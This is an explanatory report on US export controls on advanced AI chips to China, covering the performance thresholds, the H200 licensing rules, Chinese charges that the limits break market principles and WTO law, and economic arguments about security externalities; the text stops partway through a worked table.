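# Market Principles and National Security in the Dispute over Advanced Chip Exports to China

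## The chips, the licenses and the rules since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales to China of the chips used to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Both the Biden and the Trump administrations have defended the limits on national security grounds. The chips are dual-use goods, with both civilian and military uses, and Washington regards China as its chief military and technological rival. The Chinese government says the limits violate market principles. The phrase has several senses in this dispute, all based on the idea that buyers and sellers should trade without discriminatory or political interference by governments. Other critics, including American economists, free-market advocates and the chipmakers, argue that the limits do the United States more harm than good.

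Much of the argument depends on technical and legal details that have changed often. In 2025 alone, the US government cut off sales of one Nvidia chip, allowed them again three months later, and at the end of the year promised to license a far more powerful one.

### What an AI chip does and who makes it

An AI model's work consists almost entirely of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A computer's ordinary processor does this slowly because it handles only a few streams of instructions at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first built to draw video games, performs the same simple step on thousands of numbers at once. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) call this step a "multiply–accumulate", in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Since 2017,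 Nvidia's data center GPUs have also contained special circuits that do this for whole blocks of numbers. The earliest version could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third, a total of 64 multiply–accumulates, in one tick of the chip's clock.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from memory, matters nearly as much as arithmetic speed. So does the speed at which a chip can exchange results with other chips, because training a large model occupies thousands of them at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the speed of Nvidia's best data-center GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. A chip with fast memory can therefore be more useful than its modest arithmetic speed suggests, especially for running a finished model. People in the industry call the total processing capacity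 available for this work "compute".

Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, dominate the market for these chips, as Foreign Policy's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023) pointed out. AMD and Intel have since come closer to Nvidia in performance, but not by enough to weaken its dominance of the market. Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker in the world, manufactures them. Few companies could replace TSMC, because the work requires some of the most sophisticated equipment in existence, and the chips also need specialized high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

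Having so few suppliers creates an obvious point of control, but American law doesn't easily reach a chip that travels from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese customer without entering the United States. Washington's solution is the foreign direct product rule, which gives the US jurisdiction over a chip if its maker used American software, technology or production equipment, even for part of the process. Every chip factory uses at least some American machines, so in practice the rule covers every advanced GPU, as Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* explains. The rule needed that reach to work in 2022, because no other country then controlled the export of these chips.

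### How an export control works

An export control is a government rule that forbids or sets conditions on the sale of a good or technology to named countries, buyers or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These rules usually require a license rather than ban sales outright. A company must apply for one to send a chip above a performance threshold set by BIS to a listed destination. The application describes the chip, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS decides together with other agencies. The same requirement applies to a foreign company that resells the chip abroad or within its own country.

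The review policy matters most to an applicant. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a license unless there is a strong reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application on its merits. The license requirement is the same under both policies, but the odds of approval differ, and they affect whether companies apply. When BIS moved one class of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it forecast about 100 more applications a year for that reason.

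Export restrictions depend on the buyer and the intended use as well as on a chip's performance. BIS keeps lists of barred buyers, and adding a company to the main one, the Entity List, in effect stops shipments to it. The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* reports that Washington blacklisted the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba on November 23, 2026. Military and weapons uses trigger separate restrictions. The chip rules also consider where a buyer is headquartered, and treat a Chinese company's overseas branch much as they treat the parent. They apply to a whole group of countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

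### Total processing performance

A threshold needs a unit. Since October 2023 the American rules have used total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many operations a chip can perform with how precise each operation is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. By convention, a multiply–accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the formula in the regulation is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply–accumulates per second. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A typical GPU does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the product is the same for both. If the products differ, the highest one counts. Nvidia often advertises speeds that are doubled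 by "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros, but the calculation leaves out this gain.

The October 2023 rule controls a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's data sheets make the sums for its two best-known China chips easy to do. The H20, which the company designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

148 × 16 = 2,368

That is about half the threshold. The H200, which Nvidia designed for customers everywhere, performs about 989.5 trillion:

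989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The H200's processing performance is 3.3 times the threshold and 6.7 times that of the H20. Their memory bandwidths are much closer, at 4,800 gigabytes per second for the H200 and 4,000 for the H20.

The H20 only narrowly avoided the controls. BIS foresaw that a buyer might combine many small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, into one large machine, so it added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 comes under the main control if its density reaches 5.92, and a lower tier of control begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6. The H20 has a density of about 2.9, so it would have fallen into the lower tier if its TPP had been 32 points higher.

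| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia's best Blackwell chips | about 60,000 | 8,000 |

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that followed Hopper, the H200's generation. The Blackwell figure agrees with an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former White House official, in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. McGuire equates 12 million TPP, a limit in the newest American rule, with roughly 200 of the most advanced Blackwell chips.

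### The rules from October 2022 to December 2025

The rule of October 7, 2022 covered a chip only if it reached both 4,800 on speed multiplied by bit length and 600 gigabytes per second on the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. (Hindustan Times' *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* gives the second limit as memory bandwidth, but the regulation excluded data exchanged with memory.) Applications to supply such chips to China faced a presumption of denial, and companion measures restricted the sale of chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security later described the purpose as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

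Within months, Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, made for China, which kept the computing power of the originals but had slower links between chips, putting them under the second limit. In October 2023 BIS dropped that limit, so a chip with too much computing power needed a license regardless of the speed of those links. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the update also expanded the restrictions to countries in the Middle East and to overseas companies with headquarters in China. The stated aim was the same as a year before, with the added purpose of stopping products designed to fall just below the limits, but Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the new one.

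In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the license requirement to the entire world. Officials presented this rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, as a way to share American AI with trusted partners while keeping the strongest chips and models from adversaries. In May 2025, shortly before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would stifle American innovation and burden companies with paperwork. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another year and a half.

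The same administration had meanwhile tightened the rules for China itself. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, although the chip was within every published limit. According to Quartz's *Nvidia reportedly paused production on H20 chip for China*, it cited the need to safeguard "national and economic security". It reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly explained that China should get chips well below America's best and that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. The government soon made the licenses conditional on a payment of 15 percent of revenue. By then Beijing had grown wary of the H20. China's internet regulator raised concerns about alleged "backdoors", or hidden means of outside access, in the chip, and in August Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to halt production.

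Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025 and said afterward that they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell. On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months before the decision, arguing that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

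The new policy was a much larger step than the return of the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That is a reduction by a factor of about 6.7, the same as the performance ratio between the H200 and the H20.

### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the president's announcement into law five weeks later. The official purpose was still national security, but the reasoning had changed since 2022. In its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The earlier rules were based on the assumption that sales to China could only harm American security,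 but on this view they can also serve it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, sets the conditions. It replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The bureau seems to have set the limits to fit the AMD chip, which is below the TPP limit by less than one percent.

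An exporter must then certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for Americans. Total exports of a chip to China and Macau also may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States between the chip's first commercial shipment there and the date of the application. If American customers have taken a million H200s, at most 500,000 may go to China, and the allowance grows with American sales. A chip that sells only in China, as the H20 does, would have almost no allowance.

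Other conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It must also confirm that no such party will be able to use the chips remotely over the internet. The buyer has to describe how it screens its customers and secures the building. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A cloud company may not give the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the model) to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

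Finally, an independent laboratory has to check every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and hold no financial stake in any party to the sale. It may test a sample from each batch. The laboratory confirms only that the chips are no more powerful than the license application stated. To prevent misuse after delivery, BIS depends largely on the buyer's own procedures and on what the exporter can learn about them.

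The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Direct shipments from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first to qualify. The presumption also applies to sales to a Chinese company's data center in a third country. Alibaba could therefore hope for a license to install H200s in Hangzhou, but an application to send the same chips to one of its subsidiaries abroad would face a presumption of denial.

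### The position in early December 2026

BIS began issuing H200 licenses in the spring of 2026, and Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The licenses covered several hundred thousand chips. But Chinese customs officials had blocked H200 shipments as early as January, and makers of parts for the chip had paused production, according to a Financial Times account cited in *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026). Beijing kept large-scale imports on hold through the year because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic processors and depend less on American technology. By November, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

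BIS tightened American policy again that month. A rule it released on November 16 requires licenses for advanced chips bound for five countries with a high risk of diversion, or bound for data centers anywhere outside the United States that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. BIS said the rule was meant to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also formally repealed the worldwide rule of January 2025. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls, and called the measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the Global Times reported.

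The November rule did not change January's terms for sales to China itself. Chips below the October 2023 thresholds generally need no license based on their performance, though the government can require one for a particular product, as it did for the H20. The government considers licenses case by case for chips above those thresholds, such as the H200 and the MI325X, up to a TPP of 21,000 and a bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. License applications for more powerful chips, including Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, face a presumption of denial.

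Nvidia has nonetheless stopped shipping some chips to China that the rules permit it to sell there. On November 17 Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-center products, which include the H200, to China. The company had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter that ended on October 25, and it left them out of its sales forecast for the next quarter. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Beijing's import limits are one plausible cause. Another is the controversy in Washington over chip smuggling and Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which had led Huang to resign five days before the call. The board reinstated him on November 23. When Huang testified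 before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, senators asked him about smuggling and compliance, and KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports no announcement that H200 shipments to China would resume.

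## The charge that export limits break market principles and trade law

China's ministries answered the American chip rules of 2025 and 2026 in much the same words each time. On December 3, 2026, a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about Jensen Huang's appearance in Congress. Mao said she did not know the details, adding only that China's position on the chip controls was "consistent" (Beijing News, 2026). That position contains several accusations, which rest on different ideas of what a market should be, and some are much easier to defend than others.

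### What the Chinese ministries say

A statement by China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) on November 17, 2026 contains most of these accusations. It came the day after BIS restricted sales to overseas data centers that rent compute to Chinese companies. According to Global Times, the ministry complained that Washington had "generalized the concept of national security" and interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It said the American measures undermined market rules, disrupted global chip supply chains and departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, and that Beijing would take countermeasures if they continued. The ministry's Chinese text (2026) uses *shichang guize* ("market rules"), the usual phrase in these statements. A MOFCOM statement in May 2025 described "market principles" as the proper basis for cooperation between companies, according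 to Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025).

The complaint about "overstretched" national security is a claim about motives. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), Guo accused Washington of "politicizing and weaponizing trade and tech issues" to preserve its supremacy, and said the real purpose was to deprive developing countries, including China, of technological progress. On this account, security is a pretext for holding back a commercial rival. American officials have given the suspicion some support by defending chip policy on commercial grounds. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology, and Kessler justified H200 sales as good for American industry. But both were arguing for selling China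 more chips, and a government can have commercial reasons for relaxing a control it adopted for security.

MOFCOM also calls the limits discriminatory. In 2025 it opened what it called an "anti-discrimination investigation" into American measures on chips, including export controls, under China's Foreign Trade Law, which allows Beijing to respond with its own measures. In June 2026 MOFCOM spokesperson He Yongqian again urged Washington to "stop its discriminatory measures against China", Global Times reported.

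Chinese ministries use the term "long-arm jurisdiction" for American rules that apply outside the United States. When the Biden administration extended its license requirement to the whole world in January 2025, MOFCOM complained that this obstructed third parties' normal trade with China, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). That May, BIS went further and warned that using Ascend chips, the AI processors of the Chinese company Huawei, could violate American export rules, because it presumed that Huawei had obtained them in breach of those rules. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry* (2025) quotes the foreign ministry's reply that such actions "seriously violate market rules". MOFCOM warned that anyone who helped to carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A company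 in a third country could therefore face legal threats from both governments over the same chip.

### Four ideas of a fair market

The oldest idea behind "market principles" is that both sides gain from a voluntary sale. *When national security trumps comparative advantage* (Chan, 2026), an opinion article in China Daily's Hong Kong edition, starts from the economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which holds that a country gains by specializing in what it makes relatively efficiently, even if it could make everything better than its partners. Suppose an American worker can make 10 chips or 100 shirts in a month, and a Chinese worker 2 chips or 80 shirts. To make one chip, the United States gives up 10 shirts and China gives up 40. If the two countries trade at any rate between 10 and 40 shirts per chip, both end up with more than they could produce alone. An export ban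 destroys that gain whether it covers one country or all of them, so this idea does not depend on whether the ban is discriminatory.

Equal treatment is a separate demand, since a government could restrict chip exports heavily and still treat all its trading partners alike. BIS treats them differently, letting a company in Japan buy chips that it refuses to a company in Shanghai. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that the November 2026 rule was also unfair between companies because it exempts American ones, and that it therefore served commercial interests as well as security. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, the rule does exempt qualifying shipments to the five newly restricted countries from licensing if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, although the companies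 have to report them. The exemption may have a security reason, since BIS can inspect and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one, but it still gives an American cloud company in Malaysia an advantage over its Malaysian competitors.

When Beijing accuses Washington of "politicizing" trade, it invokes the ideal of a market in which price and quality determine who gets a chip, without direction from officials. A sale that two presidents arrange as part of a diplomatic bargain violates this ideal even if it increases trade. Beijing's own limits on purchases of the H200 also violate it.

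The objection to long-arm jurisdiction is that a government is exercising authority beyond its territory. Both sides accept that the foreign direct product rule covers chips made and sold abroad. They disagree over whether a chip's link to American technology entitles Washington to a say in everything that later happens to it. Chen described extending the rules to rented compute as "extraterritorial control over global digital infrastructure".

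A policy can fit one of these ideas and conflict with another. The licensing of the H200 in January 2026 allowed more voluntary exchange but also more political direction, because officials now examine each buyer. The worldwide rule of January 2025 required licenses for every country, so it singled China out less than the 2022 rule had, but it interfered with far more countries' trade.

### What the trade rules forbid

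The legal charge is more precise than the others. In 2025 MOFCOM declared that the American actions "seriously violate WTO rules". Both countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that still contains the main rules for trade in goods.

Article XI of the GATT prohibits bans and other restrictions on imports and exports, explicitly including those imposed through export licenses. There are a few exceptions, such as temporary measures against critical food shortages. The article also allows duties, taxes and other charges, on the theory that, unlike a ban, they leave buyers free to pay more for the goods.

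An early ruling under Article XI concerned chips. In 1986 Japan promised the United States that its companies would stop selling semiconductors below cost. To keep this promise, it monitored the prices of chips bound for other countries, pressed companies to raise them, and delayed export licenses for as long as three months. The European Economic Community complained, and in 1988 a GATT panel ruled that Japan had restricted exports in violation of the article, even though it had relied largely on informal pressure. The American controls of 2022 are much more formal, and BIS has presumed for most of their history that it would deny a license.

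Article I contains the most-favored-nation rule. If a member gives an advantage, including easier export formalities, to goods bound for one country, it must immediately and unconditionally give it to the same goods bound for every other member. If a chip can go to Japan without a license, China can claim the same treatment. The article compares destinations, so it does not fit Chen's complaint about American companies in Malaysia well. It better fits a possible complaint by Malaysia, because the November rule requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia but not for the same shipments to many other countries.

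The United States no longer defends the most-favored-nation rule in its present form. *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*, which it submitted to the WTO in March 2026, asks members to rethink the principle, saying it "was designed for an era of deepening convergence among trading partners". The United States wants trade privileges to depend more on what each partner gives in return. The current obligation stands until members agree to change it. China therefore has a strong case on the text of Articles I and XI, but whether it could win depends on the security exception.

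### Who decides what security requires

Article XXI of the GATT permits a state to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods to supply a military establishment "directly or indirectly", or else be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

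Much of the legal argument is about how much of the provision the words "which it considers" cover. The United States says they cover all of it, so each state decides for itself whether an action is necessary and whether one of the circumstances exists. On the narrower reading, a state decides only whether the action is necessary, and a panel of outside judges can review whether one of the circumstances exists.

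No WTO panel ruled on Article XXI, the security exception, until April 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was stopping Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel could not examine the matter further. The panel disagreed, reasoning that the article's list of circumstances would have no effect if each state could decide for itself whether they existed. Under the test it applied, a panel first determines objectively whether there is a war or an emergency, meaning something like armed conflict or a grave crisis between states. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify. The state must then explain in good faith which essential security interests it is protecting. Finally, the measure must be a plausible way to protect them. If it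 is, the panel lets the state decide whether the measure is necessary. Russia met every requirement because it was in open conflict with Ukraine.

Later panels used the same approach but sometimes rejected the exception. In 2020 one panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but saw no plausible connection between Saudi Arabia's security and its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In December 2022 panels ruled against the United States in two groups of cases. In the first, they decided that a worldwide glut of steel, which Washington had cited to defend its tariffs on steel and aluminum, was not an emergency in international relations. In the second, another panel found that the deterioration of American relations with Hong Kong was not grave enough to justify requiring goods from there to carry the label "China".

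The Trump and Biden administrations have both rejected these rulings. *Is the U.S. Going to Propose Security Exception Reforms?* (2024) recounts that American officials announced at a WTO meeting in January 2023 that they would seek an "authoritative interpretation" of Article XXI, a binding statement by the members of what the text means. The March 2026 paper made the formal proposal. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), a trade-law blog post, quotes its key passage, which says that once a member invokes the exception, the judges "would not review that invocation" and would only record it. Washington argues that security disputes are political, and that litigating them is futile because no state will abandon a measure it considers vital to its security.

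The futility argument is a reasonable prediction of how large powers behave, but it is weaker as a reading of the treaty, because the states that wrote Article XXI chose to list the circumstances in which the exception applies. A wholly self-judging exception would also let a government escape almost any trade obligation by citing security. An unnamed official made this objection in comments to Third World Network, calling the proposal "a seemingly dangerous change" that would put any American action beyond challenge.

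In December 2024, the Biden administration had offered a partial answer, suggesting that a state harmed by another's security measure could bring a "non-violation" complaint. In such a complaint, the state argues that the measure took away benefits it could reasonably have expected from the agreement, and does not have to prove that the measure is illegal. If it wins, the other side may keep the measure but should offer some compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods. For chips, that would allow a ruling on what China has lost without a ruling on whether American fears are justified. The blog post notes that the Trump administration's proposal does not specify whether this route remains open.

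### China's complaint over the 2022 rule

China challenged the chip controls at the WTO in case DS615 on December 12, 2022, three days after the organization published the steel rulings. According to the US Trade Representative's case summary, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China invoked Articles I and XI of the GATT, GATT rules on the publication and fair administration of trade regulations, and provisions of the agreements on services, investment and intellectual property.

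Adam Hodge, a spokesperson for the US Trade Representative (USTR), responded that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security issues, according to PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*. When Taiwan asked to join the talks, citing its 26 percent share of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021, the USTR replied with a letter repeating the American position that WTO panels cannot review questions of national security.

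Almost four years later, the dispute has not moved beyond consultations, the talks that must come before a panel, although a complainant can normally request a panel after 60 days. The trade representative's summary describes the case as pending and lists only steps from the consultation stage, the last in February 2023. The WTO has not ruled on the complaint, so when Chinese ministries say the controls violate WTO rules, they are stating China's side of the case.

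If China did ask for a panel, the United States would find it hard to rely on the emergency clause, because the two countries, though rivals, trade on a huge scale and their presidents have met three times this year. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes Xi greeting Trump with a hug at the airport in Shenzhen in November. The clause on supplying a military establishment suits dual-use chips better, and the panel rulings since 2019 have not rested on it. The United States could argue that compute sold to a Chinese internet company may reach the army "indirectly". China could answer that the clause refers to the purpose of the trade, and that a company buying chips to recommend videos or run a chatbot has no military purpose. The American licensing of H200s for approved commercial buyers would help China by implying that BIS can tell civilian customers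 from military ones. It would also help the United States by making the controls look less like a blanket attempt to suppress Chinese industry.

Winning a WTO case over the export limits would bring China little in practice, because the United States could appeal to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the appeal. The United States has blocked the appointment of the body's judges for years, and there have been too few to hear appeals since December 2019. Kho, McNamara and colleagues, in *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, call the result an "existential crisis" for the WTO's dispute system. China met this problem this year in a case about American tax credits for clean energy. South Centre's *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) reports that the WTO published the panel's report on January 30 and the United States appealed on February 24. Members then had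 to drop the ruling from the agenda of the meeting that would have adopted it, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*. Without adoption, a ruling does not bind the loser, and the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

That probably explains much of Beijing's patience with DS615. Beijing may also be patient because a precise ruling on security restrictions would apply to China's own restrictions too. Meanwhile, it can use Chinese law without a WTO panel, as it did with the anti-discrimination investigation.

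### The free-market case in the United States

Some of the controls' most committed American critics have no sympathy for Beijing. In *Government control of chip sales has a shocking downside* (2026), Stephen Moore, an economist and co-founder of the pro-growth campaign group Unleash Prosperity Now, objects that "politicians and bureaucrats" have taken over decisions about the chip trade that belong to the market. He compares export controls to a tariff that Americans impose on their own products. He also accuses AI companies, led by Anthropic, of lobbying against chip sales because they fear Chinese competition, and likens them to an airline that wants Washington to stop Boeing from selling planes to a foreign carrier.

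The comparison works only if we set security aside. Nobody supposes that a passenger jet in a foreign airline's fleet threatens the United States, whereas the government controls AI chips because they may strengthen the Chinese military. A lobbyist with a selfish motive may still be right about the danger. Moore grants that export controls sometimes make sense for national security, but argues that these particular ones fail because they encourage China to make its own chips. That is a claim about consequences, which evidence could settle, and it does not rely on the principle that governments should never choose an exporter's customers.

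Libertarian writers hold to the principle more firmly. In *The US Chip Blockade Against China Is Creating Unplanned Consequences*, written for the free-market Mises Institute, Macovei attacked the first controls soon after the Biden administration announced them. Macovei likens American chip policy to socialist central planning, arguing that banks and entrepreneurs cannot know in advance which investments will succeed and that there is no reason to expect officials, who risk other people's money, to do better. Macovei also warns that trade restrictions make war more likely, because China may become more belligerent if it sees its economic opportunities blocked. Mises Wire's *American Chip "Independence"* objects that the 2022 rules placed a heavy burden on South Korea, a friendly country that had never asked for it, by leaving the chipmaker SK Hynix unsure whether it could keep its large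 factory in the Chinese city of Wuxi. This complaint closely resembles Beijing's objection to long-arm jurisdiction.

The argument about planning applies mainly to subsidies and is weaker against export controls. Officials who hand out subsidies have to predict which factory will make money, and investors do that better because they can see from prices and profits when they are wrong. Reviewing an export license requires judging whether the buyer will help an adversary's army. Market prices reveal little about that, and the buyer has a strong reason to conceal it. Private exporters therefore have no obvious advantage over officials in judging buyers.

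The argument applies much better to the details of the newer rules. The export cap of January 2026 gives priority to American customers, so the government is allocating a scarce product between groups of customers, and it needs to know a great deal about production and demand to do that well. A flat ban interferes more with trade, but officials need to know less to run it, so an economist who dislikes planning could reasonably prefer either.

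### Adam Smith and the exception for defense

Free traders have accepted an exception for defense since the theory of free trade began. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith made defense the first of two cases in which a country should restrict foreign commerce to favor its own industry. His example was the Navigation Acts, which Parliament had passed from 1651 onward to keep foreign ships out of much of England's trade. They generally required goods from Asia, Africa and America to arrive in English ships with mostly English crews.

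Adam Smith admitted that the Navigation Acts did not make England richer. They reduced the number of foreign ships that came to trade, so the English paid more for foreign goods and got less for their own. But merchant ships trained the sailors the navy would need in a war. The acts also weakened the Dutch, whom Smith considered the only naval power that could endanger England. Smith concluded that defense was "of much more importance than opulence" and that the acts were perhaps the wisest of all England's commercial regulations.

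The parallel with chips is closer than supporters of the controls usually notice, because Smith approved of a law whose benefits included weakening a rival's military. His argument rebuts the view that a trade restriction must be wrong simply because it makes both countries poorer, but it doesn't show that any given restriction provides enough security to be worth its cost. Economists have since worked out more formally when one does.

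Another chapter of the same book supports the critics' case. Britain in Smith's time banned the export of certain machines and tools, and punished skilled workers who took their trades abroad. Smith wrote with contempt that these laws were meant to promote British manufactures "by the depression of those of all our neighbours". The machine bans resemble the chip controls more than the Navigation Acts do, because they withheld advanced equipment from foreign industry. Smith objected to their commercial purpose, so supporters of the chip controls can cite him only if the aim really is to limit military power. Beijing denies that it is, and accuses Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries.

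### China's own subsidies and controls

American companies and officials often reply that China is in no position to lecture others about markets. In comments to the US Trade Representative, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, complained that Chinese central, provincial and local governments subsidize chip manufacturing, require the use of domestic chips, write discriminatory technical standards and favor Chinese suppliers in government purchasing (SIA, 2025). MOFCOM itself announced an investigation that could lead to new duties on American chips in the same statement that accused the United States of violating WTO rules. The investigation covered simple analog chips, whose import volume had risen by 37 percent from 2022 to 2024 while their prices fell by 52 percent. WTO rules allow such duties if a government proves that foreign companies sold at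 unfairly low prices and damaged its own industry, but the duties would still reduce trade.

China also restricts exports on security grounds. On November 30, 2026, less than two weeks after condemning the new American rule, it announced license requirements for certain legged robots and their software, effective December 29. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* reported that the criteria include a robot's weight, speed and ability to jump. BIS similarly uses processing performance and memory bandwidth as criteria for chips. MOFCOM said that the robots were dual-use goods, suitable for tasks such as reconnaissance, and that controlling them was consistent with "international practice". PTI's *China Imposes Export Controls On Legged Robots, Related Technologies* (2026) reported that Beijing had also recently restricted exports of tunnel boring machines.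 China's controls on rare-earth metals are better known than either of these measures.

None of this makes the American controls lawful. A WTO member that breaks the rules is still protected by them, and other members' remedy is to bring a complaint. Several governments have done so and won, including the United States, which in 2014 won a case under Article XI against Chinese export quotas on rare earths. Chinese subsidies also do not cancel the gains from a particular sale of chips to a willing buyer. The reply is more persuasive to those who see trade rules as a bargain, as Washington increasingly does, because a party that persistently breaks a bargain has less right to expect the other to keep it.

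Beijing requires export licenses for robots because an army could use them, so it has accepted that states may restrict civilian technology for security. It can still challenge how far the American rules go and whom they single out. Its robot controls, on their face, apply to buyers everywhere, which gives it some ground for calling the American country lists discriminatory. But it undermined that position by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals with military and electronic uses, to the United States alone, a ban it later suspended. Beijing is also poorly placed to object to long-arm jurisdiction, because the rare-earth rules it issued in October 2025, and then suspended, covered some goods made outside China. Singapore or Malaysia could object to American control over their trade without having to explain rules like these.

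## Why a free market may sell too many sensitive goods

Adam Smith judged that defense was worth some lost wealth. Modern economists who defend export limits make a narrower argument, that a company may make a sale that leaves its own country worse off because it counts only its own profit. If an Nvidia chip ends up helping the Chinese military, the harm falls on Americans in general and does not appear in Nvidia's accounts. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality, and the textbook example is a factory's smoke. A national-security externality is a harm or benefit to a country's security that private buyers and sellers do not consider when they trade.

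### Profit minus harm

For the country as a whole, the sum is simple:

national gain = profit − security harm

An exporter keeps selling as long as one more chip adds to its profit. The country gains from that chip only if the profit on it exceeds the harm it does. So if every chip does some harm, the exporter sells too many.

Suppose an American company can sell chips to a rival country in large batches. The first batch earns $10 billion in profit, and each later batch earns $2 billion less than the one before, because the buyers willing to pay the most buy first. Each batch does $5 billion of harm to American security.

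| Batches sold | Profit ($bn) | Security harm ($bn) | National gain ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
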